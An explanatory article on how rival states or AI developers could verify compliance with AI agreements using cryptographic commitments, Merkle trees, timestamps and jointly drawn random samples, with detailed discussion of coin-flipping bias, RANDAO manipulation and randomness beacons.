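# Verifiable commitments and random checks for agreements on AI

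## What problem do commitments and random checks solve?

Verifiable commitments and random checks let a party to an agreement show that it is complying while nearly all of its records stay private. The party first fixes its records by publishing a short value computed from them. It then reveals only a few records, chosen at random. The method combines audit sampling with cryptography, and since at least 2023 researchers have proposed it for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) between rival companies or states. Interest has grown since. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a hardware firm that is building a pilot system.

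### The dilemma

Two AI powers might each accept a limit on what they build if the other kept to it too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that one-sided restraint could put a state at a disadvantage, so states may refuse limits that they cannot trust others to observe. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote his answer in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* as a sign of how contested unilateral restraint is. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) points out a similar problem for companies, which may have no way to tell whether their competitors are being as careful as they are, even when all of them would prefer more testing.

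How much verification matters depends on the stakes. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments are likely to be as unconcerned about secret violations of an AI agreement if they see AI as a decisive strategic asset.

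The obvious remedy, full inspection, would expose everything in A's data centres to B's inspectors, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), the code that produced them, customers' data and any military work run on the same machines. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model, so an inspection could give away the thing being inspected, which doesn't happen when an inspector looks at a missile. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it is older than AI. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could then use against him.

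At the other extreme, A could simply give its word. That would be easy, but it would prove nothing, since A would say the same if it were cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

B also cannot settle the matter by watching from a distance. Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, but the chips inside are general-purpose. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Spies may learn more, but their government may be unable to use what they find because publishing it would reveal the source.

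### What an agreement might need checked

Training is the process of creating a model, in which a program works through very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights a little at each step. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of chips, often many more, for weeks or months. Inference is the use of a finished model. When a customer sends a question, the chips use the weights to compute an answer but don't change them.

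An agreement might depend on the claim that certain hardware was used only to run AI models, not to train them. This would suit rivals who wanted to pause the development of new models but keep selling the ones they had. A second claim is that the hardware ran only approved models, such as those that had passed a safety test. Amodo lists versions of both claims among those its tools might support. A third is that no training run exceeded a size limit, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it used.

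The limit on the size of training runs stands in for a direct ban on dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the absence of large training runs as its objective because, it argues, people understand the dangers of AI too poorly for a direct ban. A party could therefore comply fully with the limit and still build something harmful. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the right rule as a separate problem, and random checks do not solve it.

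All three claims are negative: no training, no other models, no oversized run. Negative claims are hard to prove. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but it has no equally simple way to show that it lacks one. Shavit and Harack et al. both address this by accounting for what did happen. A set of chips can do only so much work in a month, so the more of that capacity A can trace to permitted jobs, the less is left for forbidden ones. A can then support the claim "We trained nothing" with a long list of what each machine was doing, which B can check.

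### Prover, verifier and commitment

The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence of it. Computer scientists coined these terms for security protocols. In a treaty between two states, each would normally play both roles. The verifier does not trust the prover. Both Shavit and Harack et al. assume the prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which will cheat if it expects to escape notice but not if it is likely enough to be caught.

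The verifier's main tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file of any length. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A commitment is a published value, commonly made with hashes, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Opening the commitment means revealing the data later so that others can recompute the value and check whether it matches.

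A prover can commit to a great many records and open only some of them. If these are chosen by chance, the opened records are a random sample and the full set is the population. Harack and colleagues describe how this benefits both sides, since the prover discloses very little private data while the verifier can check a far larger set.

### Ten thousand job records

Party A runs a data centre that handles 10,000 jobs a month. A job might be a batch of customer questions or a stretch of computing for A's own engineers. A logs which model ran each job, on which chips, for how long, and with what input and output. A has promised party B that none of these jobs breaks the limit set in their agreement. B wants evidence of this, but A will not hand over the log.

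At the end of the month, A commits to all 10,000 records and gives B the commitment. A random draw that A cannot influence then picks 300 record numbers. A opens those 300 records and keeps the other 9,700 closed. B checks each opened record against the commitment to make sure it is the one A fixed earlier, and then checks it against the limit.

The steps must run in the order commit, draw, open. If the draw came first, A would learn that B will ask for records 17, 52, 88 and 297 others, and could rewrite any of those 300 that show a violation before committing to the log. Every opening would match, because A committed to the forged versions, and the audit would come out clean even if all of the other 9,700 jobs had broken the limit. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) designs its audit protocol around this danger.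 Because whoever holds digital data can alter or invent it after learning what an auditor will look at, the protocol requires the data to be fixed before anyone knows the selection. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking the output of AI models that run on many separate computers, uses the same order under the name "commit-then-sample".

Letting A open records before the draw is no better, because A would choose 300 clean ones and B would learn only that A has at least 300 clean records.

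Even with the steps in the right order, A can still refuse to open a selected record, for example by saying that the file for job 4,417 is missing. Karamuk and colleagues have the verifier count any selected item that isn't opened as a failure, and Shavit likewise treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. This rule is harsh on a prover that really has lost a file, but without it a prover could hide any incriminating record by claiming to have lost it.

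A commitment also doesn't ensure that a record is true. A could run a forbidden training job, log it as customer questions, and commit to the false entry. The commitment only stops A from changing the entry afterwards. To catch the lie, B needs some way to test an opened record against what the machines did, for example by running the job again and comparing the results.

Opening 300 records still means disclosing 300 records, and some may contain customer data or weights, but B does not have to read them itself. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where software compares the revealed data with the earlier commitments, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. Cankaya and colleagues describe a similar design in which B receives hashes of the traffic that enters and leaves A's data centre. When B later challenges some of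 the hashes, A sends the underlying data to a protected facility and never to B directly. The privacy of the opened records depends on building a facility that two rival states would both trust, which is a serious project in itself.

### Why chance helps

If B always inspected the first 300 jobs of the month, A would follow the agreement on those and do as it liked on the rest. The same problem arises with any selection rule that A can predict. With a random draw, A has to commit to its records before it knows which ones B will inspect, so any record could be among the 3 per cent that B checks.

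Random checks deter large violations more than small ones. A single forbidden job has a 3 per cent chance of being selected, which may not worry A much. If there were a hundred, the chance of all of them escaping in a given month would be less than 5 per cent. This suits AI agreements rather well, because the violation that worries states most is a large training run, which uses a lot of hardware for a long time and would leave traces in many records. A might try to split the run into a thousand small jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues consider that case and conclude that testing a random portion of the small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt.

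Random checks can also sample things other than jobs. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, an early version of the idea for AI, each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random selection of the chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks within a single answer from a model. The prover commits to the intermediate results of the whole calculation and opens a small number of them along randomly chosen paths from output back to input. Producing a proof this way takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for cryptographic proofs that cover the entire calculation.

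### What the method needs

Four conditions must hold, whatever the items are. First, the list of records must be complete, because the draw selects only from what A has listed and will never include a job on hardware that B does not know about. Second, the draw must be fair, so that neither side can predict it, steer it, or secretly repeat it until it gives a convenient sample. Third, B must be able to tell reliably whether each opened record is true or a plausible forgery. Fourth, a failed check must have a consequence serious enough that A would rather not cheat than accept it.

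## How can a party fix its records without showing them?

Party A commits to one of its 10,000 job records by combining the record with a secret random number and publishing the result, c. To open the commitment, A reveals the record and the random number, and B repeats the calculation to check whether it gives c.

A commitment scheme must be hiding, which protects A by ensuring that B can learn nothing about the record from c. It must also be binding, which protects B by ensuring that A cannot find a second record that also opens c.

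Either property can be unconditional, meaning that it holds even against unlimited computing power, or computational, meaning that an attack would take more computing power than anyone has. No scheme can make both unconditional. If only one record fits c, B could use unlimited computing power to try every possible record and random number until one pair gave c, and so learn the record. If many records fit c, even unlimited computing power would not tell B which one A had used, but it would let A find a second record that opens c. The designer therefore has to choose which side bears the risk of a future breakthrough.

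### The salted hash

The simplest scheme sets c = H(salt, record), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes, and the salt is the secret random number. Karamuk and colleagues give each item its own 32-byte salt. They hash the record, then hash the result with the salt and a fixed tag, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for another purpose as a commitment.

Without the salt, B could work out A's log entries by guessing. Suppose an entry names one of 20 models, one of 500 groups of chips, a starting minute within the month and a length of up to 1,440 minutes. That makes about 620 billion possible entries. A good graphics card computes more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so B could hash every possible entry in about a minute and see which ones match A's list. Longer records are harder to guess, but if B suspected A of running a particular published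 model, it could hash that model's weights and look for the same value in the list.

With a salt, B would have to guess both the record and the salt, and a 32-byte salt has about 10^77 possible values. Each record needs its own salt, because A reveals the salt when it opens a record, and a shared salt would then let B test guesses about all the others.

Binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than 32-byte values, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial takes about 2^128 attempts. With unlimited computing power, A could find a collision, and B could at least rule out some records. Binding and hiding therefore both depend on these attacks requiring too much computation, and so far they require far more than anyone can do.

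### The Pedersen commitment

A scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991 makes the hiding unconditional. It works in a group, a set of values that can be multiplied together without ever leaving the set. Two members of the group, g and h, are public. To commit to a number m, A picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^m h^r.

Here m might be the hash of a record, or a quantity such as the number of arithmetic operations a job used.

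A toy version uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing each product by 23. The powers of 2 go through 11 different values before they repeat, so m and r can each be any whole number from 0 to 10. If A commits to m = 5 with r = 4, it publishes the remainder of 32 × 81, which is 16. But m = 7 with r = 1 also gives 16, and every other m gives 16 with exactly one value of r. Since A chose r at random, seeing 16 leaves each m as likely as before, so B learns nothing about m, however much computing power it has.

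The same fact threatens the binding, because if A can find the pair (7, 1), it can open its commitment to 5 as a commitment to 7. To find that pair, A needs the exponent that gives h as a power of g, which is 8 here because 3 = 2^8. In a group of realistic size, finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer is known to solve in a reasonable time. Finding a second opening is just as hard, because anyone who holds two different openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) of the same commitment can compute the exponent as (m − m′)/(r′ − r), with division carried out in the group's own arithmetic. A must not choose h, because it could pick the exponent first and then cheat. The parties should instead derive h from some public text by a method that leaves nobody any choice.

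A can also multiply the Pedersen commitments for two jobs to get a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so it could open the total number of operations for the month without opening any single job. That would suit a limit on the size of training runs. However, A could cheat by entering a negative number for one job to cancel out another, so it would have to add a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement) that every number lies in a sensible range. For records that A will open whole or not at all, the hash is simpler and sufficient.

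### One hash for the whole log

If A hashed its entire log as one file, it would have to reveal the entire log to open any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. With eight records, A first makes a salted hash of each, c1 to c8. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains.

```
                     root
              /                \
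          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
       h12     h34          h56     h78
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     c1  c2  c3  c4       c5  c6  c7  c8
```

A publishes only the root. To open record 3, it gives B the record, its salt, and the hashes c4, h12 and h5678. B computes c3 from the record and salt, then h34 from c3 and c4, then h1234 from h12 and h34, and finally the root from h1234 and h5678. If the result matches the published root, record 3 is the one A committed to. To pass off a different record, A would need a hash collision somewhere along that path. The order in which B combines the hashes depends on the record's place in the tree, so A cannot answer a request for record 3 with record 6.

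Opening record 3 also gives B the value c4, the commitment to a neighbouring record that nobody selected. Without salts, B could start guessing that record's contents as well.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. Ten thousand records is between 2^13 and 2^14, so A fills the empty places in the tree with dummy values and opens any record with 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Opening all 300 sampled records takes about 134 kilobytes of hashes. The root does not show how many records the tree contains, so A must also commit to that number before the draw.

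A's log is small enough that A could manage without the tree. Karamuk and colleagues send the full list of item hashes, at 67 bytes an item, which would come to less than a megabyte for A's log. The tree becomes useful with very large populations. For a billion records, the full list would take 67 gigabytes, whereas the tree would require sending only one root, plus 30 hashes for each record opened.

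Some of the items are themselves very large. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing cloud providers that commits to model weights and the intermediate states of training. Hashing such data from start to finish would slow training, so the system cuts each array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the AI chips and combines the results into one commitment.

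### Signatures and clocks

A signs the root so that B can check that it came from A, and so that A cannot later disown it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Karamuk and colleagues have the prover sign the number of items and the sampling rate along with the hashes, so that it cannot dispute them later either.

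There must also be evidence that A committed before the random draw, and A's own word is weak evidence. If B receives the root directly, B can rely on its own clock, though A will want a signed receipt in case B later claims to have received a different root. Convincing anyone else, such as a third state, requires an independent timestamp. In the design by Karamuk and colleagues, several servers under separate operators each note the time a commitment arrives and sign a receipt. A server must refuse any commitment that arrives less than a second before the random value that will pick the sample. The verifier names in advance the servers whose receipts it requires, and a backdated commitment fails if at least one of them is honest. The receipts can still be checked if the servers later disappear. Committing to 100,000 items took only 200 milliseconds.

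A signature on a receipt proves only that the server reported a certain time. If every required server reports a false time, the signatures will still be valid.

### What a commitment cannot show

A party can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. Jin and colleagues distinguish between checking that the stored data is still what the provider recorded and checking that the provider did the computation honestly. Matching hashes show that the data hasn't changed. Checking the computation requires re-running part of it, and their system then compares the numbers directly, because rounding differences too small to matter would still change a hash.

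A timestamp also proves only that a record existed by a certain time, not when A wrote it. If A commits once a month, it can fabricate the whole month's log just before committing. Committing every hour leaves much less time for fabrication, especially if the entries have to agree with one another and with hashes of network traffic from a device that A does not control.

There may even be no record behind an entry. A could put 32 random bytes in the list and hope that the draw doesn't select them.

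### How long the protection must last

Binding has to hold until the last opening. If B may ask for records up to ten years old, A has ten years to find a way to change them, and must keep every record and salt for that long. Hiding has to last longer, since B can keep the commitments forever and attack the unopened ones when better methods arrive. For some government records, that could mean most of a century. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, mentions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

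The two schemes differ in how they hold up over time. Suppose someone discovers in 2031 how to find collisions in SHA-256, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. A still couldn't use the attack to change a record under a root it published in 2026, because it would need a new file that matches one particular existing hash, and that is far harder to find. Researchers found collisions for the older hash function MD5 in 2004, but their attack did not let anyone match a file that already existed. The SHA-256 attack would help A only if A had secretly known of it in 2026 and prepared its pairs in advance.

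Pedersen commitments have no such backup. Anyone who learns the exponent that links g and h can reopen any commitment made with g and h, old or new, to any value. The commitments still hide their contents permanently.

A large quantum computer would break the binding of Pedersen commitments, because Shor's algorithm (1994) computes discrete logarithms efficiently on such a machine. An attacker could also forge the common signatures that rest on the same problem, including Ed25519, which Karamuk and colleagues use. Hashes are much more resistant. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for guessing a 32-byte salt, still needs about 2^128 steps, and a longer hash restores any security margin lost.

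This is a reason to use hashes in a long-running agreement and to keep Pedersen commitments for sums that A will open soon. A can also renew its old commitments while the current hash function is still sound, by hashing the old records and receipts again with a newer function and getting a new timestamp.

### The findings of late 2026

Two separate pieces of news in a single week raised the question of how far anyone can rely on such forecasts.

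On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice problems underlie the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind these standards use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had believed possible. At the sizes in actual use, though, the attack is far slower than older ones, and would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. The group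 expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December, after assessing the results, that it remained confident in the standards.

Salted hashes and Pedersen commitments do not use lattices, so these results do not affect them. The results matter for the signatures on A's roots if A adopts ML-DSA.

The second piece of news may be more relevant. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, but said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers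 and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

The NSA told operators to look for EdDSA signatures (the family that includes Ed25519), pairing-based cryptography, and elliptic curves other than two large ones. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, the usual setting for Pedersen commitments, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve P-384 and long RSA keys, so the agency would have named them whether or not there was a new attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance does not say that anyone has broken the listed methods.

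If Valsorda is right, anyone with the attack could reopen Pedersen commitments on those curves and forge Ed25519 receipts with any date they liked. Officials have stressed that the public has little to fear. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but expected it to remain "the domain of national security". That reassurance is weaker for a treaty, where the prover may be a state with its own national security agency. The US government also knows details that it has not published, so a rival would have good reason to refuse any scheme that relies on the suspect mathematics.

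Nothing in these announcements points to hash functions. The closest finding came earlier, in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on AES, a widely used cipher that, like SHA-256, scrambles data in repeated rounds. The attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the real one. Trust in hash functions still rests on experience, since nobody has proved that SHA-256 resists attack. AI systems are now testing such assumptions much faster than people did.

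Parties to an agreement signed today could commit to their records with salted hashes and have each root signed twice, using methods that rest on different mathematics. CIRG recommends such combinations in general, along with systems in which one method can quickly replace another. One of the two signatures could rest only on hashes, as one of NIST's 2024 standards does. The parties could also print each root in a newspaper, which would date it without a signature. The random draw is harder to protect in this way. Karamuk and colleagues pick the sample with a public randomness beacon that produces its values with pairing-based signatures, which are on the NSA's list. A prover that could break these signatures would know the sample in advance.

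## How can rivals draw a random number that neither controls?

The audit of A's 10,000 job records needs a random number to pick the 300 that A must open. If A supplied the number, it could choose one that selects no records containing violations. If B supplied it, B could pick the records that reveal most about A's business and claim the choice was random. The two sides need a coin-flipping protocol, a procedure that lets parties who distrust each other produce a random value together.

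Blum (1981) introduced the problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and have to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads over the phone and then have to trust Alice when she says he lost. In Blum's protocol, Alice commits to a number, Bob guesses a hidden property of it (in effect, whether it is even or odd), and Alice then opens the commitment to show whether he guessed right.

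### Two bits, four cases

In a common variant, both sides follow the same steps. A and B each pick a bit, 0 or 1, and send the other a commitment to it, such as a salted hash. Once both commitments have arrived, each side opens its own. The result is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

| A's bit | B's bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
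| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose B tosses a fair coin for its bit and A cheats. The result equals B's toss if A commits to 0 and the opposite of B's toss if A commits to 1, so it is 0 or 1 with equal chance however A chooses its bit. A cannot adapt its bit to B's, because B's commitment hides the toss and A's own commitment stops it from changing its bit later. The same holds with the roles reversed, so one honest party is enough for a fair result, as long as both parties finish.

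The protocol must also prevent copying. B could send A's commitment back to A, wait for A to open it, and repeat the same opening. The bits would then always match, so the result would be 0. To prevent this, each side includes its own name in what it hashes.

For the audit, each side commits to a 256-bit string, and they XOR the two strings bit by bit. A public program then turns the resulting seed into 300 record numbers.

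### The party that opens last

One side has to open its commitment first. If B does, A can work out the result before sending its own opening. If A dislikes the result, it can stop replying and claim the connection failed. If B then has to toss a coin by itself instead, A gets the result it wants half the time at the first attempt and another quarter of the time from B's toss, or three quarters in all.

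Blum addressed this problem in a footnote. The parties sign their messages, and a judge forces anyone who breaks off the protocol to finish it. Rival states have no such judge, and signatures alone do not show who broke off, since A can insist that it sent its opening and that B ignored it.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that a longer protocol, in which the result emerges gradually, cannot remove the advantage. The proof covers any protocol of r rounds in which A sends a message and B replies in each round, and a party must still produce a bit if the other quits. If honest parties always end with the same bit, one side can bias the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2), where bias is the distance between the probability of a result and one half. Better cryptography does not help, because the cheater needs no special computing power and follows the protocol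 honestly until it quits at a well-chosen moment.

The proof uses each side's fallback bit, which is the bit it would output if the other side quit at that point in the protocol. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so if they are fair they match with probability ½. At the end they always match. The probability of a match therefore rises by ½ over the protocol's 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

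Suppose A sends that message and wants B to output 0. If A's own fallback is 0, A sends the message and then quits, which leaves B with a new fallback that is more likely to match A's. If A's fallback is 1, A quits without sending, which leaves B with the old one. A mirror-image strategy aims for 1. Cleve shows that the success rates of the two strategies add up to 1 plus the rise in the probability that the fallbacks match, so at least one strategy succeeds with probability ½ + 1/(8r) or better. The exact bound is slightly lower because the first fallbacks might not be fair.

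By this bound, keeping the bias below one in a million would take at least 125,000 rounds. The simplest protocol with many rounds needs far more. It flips r coins and takes the majority. A party that quits can spoil one flip, but this matters only when the other flips are almost tied. The chance of such a tie is inversely proportional to the square root of r, so cutting the bias a hundredfold takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

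More than twenty years later, Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* gave a protocol whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, the fastest rate Cleve's bound allows. The protocol hides which round fixes the result. In each round, both parties learn a bit. Before the hidden round, which is chosen at random, these bits are unrelated coin tosses. From that round on, both parties get the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other outputs its bit from the previous round.

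A party that quits before the secret round leaves the other with a random bit, and after that round the other already has the final result. A cheater can gain only by quitting in the secret round, after seeing the result but before the other side does, and it cannot tell from the bit that the round has come. A trusted dealer could prepare all these bits in advance. Moran and colleagues replace the dealer with a joint computation that gives each side half of the information about every bit, so the two must swap halves round by round. With r rounds, the bias is about 1/(4r), or 1 per cent for about 25 rounds.

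### Making it costly to quit

Cleve's theorem applies when the honest party must accept some result after the other side quits. An inspection agreement can drop that requirement and count a refusal to finish the draw as a failed check. Then A gains nothing by abandoning a sample that would expose it.

It also helps if A always opens first, because then only B can see the result early. B's only reason to quit would be disappointment with the sample, and the agreement could make B forfeit that month's inspection if it quit. Both sides could send their messages through several third parties that sign receipts to settle arguments about who stopped.

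The drawback is that honest accidents count as refusals. Karamuk and colleagues accept this in their audit protocol. A genuine fault at one required server fails the whole audit, because allowing a second draw would let a prover abandon any draw it disliked and blame the server. Such faults may not be rare. In one of their tests, with artificial delays of up to three seconds, 14 of 140 commitments failed to register at all three servers.

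Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger), shows what happens when quitting costs only a little. Participants deposit money, called their stake, for the chance to add blocks of transactions and earn rewards. One participant may propose a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots make up an epoch. A running random value called RANDAO determines who will propose blocks in a later epoch. Each proposer signs the current epoch's number, and the system XORs a hash of the signature into RANDAO.

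The signature serves here as a verifiable random function, which gives exactly one output for each input. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output, but it comes with a proof that anyone can check against the public key. A proposer therefore can't choose the value it contributes, but it can contribute nothing by not proposing its block. Someone who controls the last two slots of an epoch can compute four possible values of RANDAO (by proposing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither) and pick the one they prefer. Someone who controls the last k slots can pick from 2^k values.

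Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the most a participant could gain by manipulating the draw. With 5 per cent of the total stake, a participant could propose 5.048 per cent of the blocks, and with 20 per cent it could propose 20.68 per cent. The gains are small because a participant loses the reward for every block it skips, and because one participant rarely controls several slots in a row at the end of an epoch.

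The same weakness would matter far more in an audit. Suppose A made the last five contributions to the draw and had a hundred forbidden jobs in its log. A could choose among 32 samples, and the chance that at least one of them missed all hundred jobs would be about 78 per cent. With a single draw, the chance would be less than 5 per cent.

Stiffer penalties can restore honest behaviour. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, found that manipulation becomes more attractive when part of a skipped block's reward carries over to the next block, or when consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. They then added fines for skipped slots, with larger fines towards the end of the epoch and for several misses in a row. With large enough fines, a participant could gain almost nothing by breaking the rules. But setting the fine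 requires some idea of what cheating is worth, and nobody can reliably estimate the value of hiding a large training run.

A delay function also removes the temptation, because nobody can know the result in time to react to it. It takes a fixed number of steps that must be done in sequence, so extra computers do not speed it up, but anyone can check the answer quickly. One example repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number whose factors nobody knows. Suppose both sides publish their random strings by noon, without commitments, and the XOR of the strings goes into a function that takes an hour. A might see B's string a minute before the deadline, but it could not work out in that minute which string of its own would help. The method depends on a good estimate of the fastest hardware. A state with secret chips a hundred times faster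 than estimated would have the answer in 36 seconds, before the deadline.

### Randomness beacons

Adding parties gets around Cleve's bound if most of them are honest, and Moran and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist in that case. A randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule, builds on this idea. Nobody can predict the values before they are published, and anyone can check them afterwards. Karamuk and colleagues use the quicknet beacon, which runs on open-source software called drand. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, operates the beacon.

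When the operators set up the beacon, they jointly create a public key and a matching secret key s, but nobody ever holds s. Each operator's computer, or node, holds only a share of it. When quicknet launched, any 12 of its 22 nodes could act together, according to *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023). With a threshold of 12, the shares are points on a secret polynomial of degree 11 whose value at zero is s. It takes 12 points to determine such a polynomial.

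A new round begins every three seconds. Each node converts the round number into a member P of a mathematical group, raises P to the power of its share, and sends the result, a partial signature, to the other nodes. Anyone with 12 partial signatures can combine them into P^s, because s is a weighted sum of any 12 shares and the weights are public. P^s is the full signature on the round number, and its hash is the random value. Anyone can check the signature against the public key with a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves that compares exponents without revealing them. Cryptographers call this a threshold BLS signature, after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, who invented the underlying scheme.

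Any 12 nodes will produce the same P^s. An operator who dislikes the coming value can withhold their node's contribution, but the other nodes will finish without it and get the same number. The system has also proved durable. drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) describes a check on a value from round 20,986,100, after two years of operation.

If 12 nodes colluded, they could compute s and with it every future value. drand's *Security Model* explains that they still could not change any value, since s and the round number determine them all. For an audit, though, knowing the values in advance would be enough to defeat the draw. Eleven of the 22 nodes could also halt the beacon by going silent. An attacker that knocked enough of the other nodes offline could make its own partial signature the last one needed, see the value first and delay its release.

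Operators can replace all the shares from time to time without changing the public key, which makes any share stolen earlier useless. This protects only against a thief who has not yet collected 12 shares, because s stays the same.

Operators are also less independent if they all run the same software. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw that entered drand in June 2024. It let one operator issue commands in the name of the others, expel them step by step, lower the threshold until its own nodes could meet it, and recover the secret key. A member of the League reported the flaw in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody used it on a major network, because the expulsions would have been obvious. An attack on the pairings, which the NSA's December 2026 warning covers, might leave no such trace.

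### Laboratories and dice

NIST has run a simpler kind of beacon, which publishes 512 random bits a minute and signs them with NIST's key. The signature proves that the bits came from NIST, but not that NIST drew them at random or kept them secret until publication. A rival state would have reason to distrust NIST, which once standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe the NSA designed with a back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

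The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which NIST built with the University of Colorado Boulder, uses a Bell test to show that the outcomes of its measurements were not fixed in advance. It sends pairs of entangled photons to two detectors 110 metres apart and measures them 250,000 times a second. The two sets of measurements agree more closely than they could if each photon's result had been set from the start. A program then extracts 512 bits from millions of measurements. NIST reports that 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded in the first 40 days. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of 2^−64 on the error in the bits' uniformity multiplied by the rate of success.

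CURBy also records each step in linked chains of hashes, so an operator who wanted to alter the data afterwards would have to alter several organisations' records at once. For people who trust the laboratory, this is probably the best-documented randomness available. A foreign government still has to trust that the recorded measurements came from the detectors, because a computer could invent measurements that pass the same test.

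Rivals can also roll dice, which takes no cryptography or physics laboratory. Some US election auditors roll ten-sided dice in public to seed their samples. Two states could each have an official roll a ten-sided die under a cup, lift the cups together, add the numbers and keep the last digit. That digit is fair if at least one die is fair, for the same reason that one random bit is enough in the XOR. Twenty digits give 10^20 possible seeds, and everyone present would see if an official walked out halfway. The drawbacks are that the two sides have to meet for each draw and that anyone who was not in the room has to rely on witnesses.

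### Public draws and private choices

All these methods announce the result to everyone at about the same time, which suits a draw from fixed records. A has already committed to its log, so learning which 300 records it must open doesn't help it. Any third party can repeat the calculation to confirm that B did not steer the sample.

A beacon does not suit a surprise visit. If it selected one of A's data centres at nine in the morning and the inspectors arrived at four, A would have seven hours to stop a forbidden job and clear up. B should choose the site privately and tell A only on arrival, but then nobody else can tell whether B chose at random. Karamuk and colleagues make this criticism of TRUCE, a system for auditing private AI tests, whose auditor picks the items. With site visits, A may suspect that B chose the site with the most to spy on, and B cannot prove otherwise.

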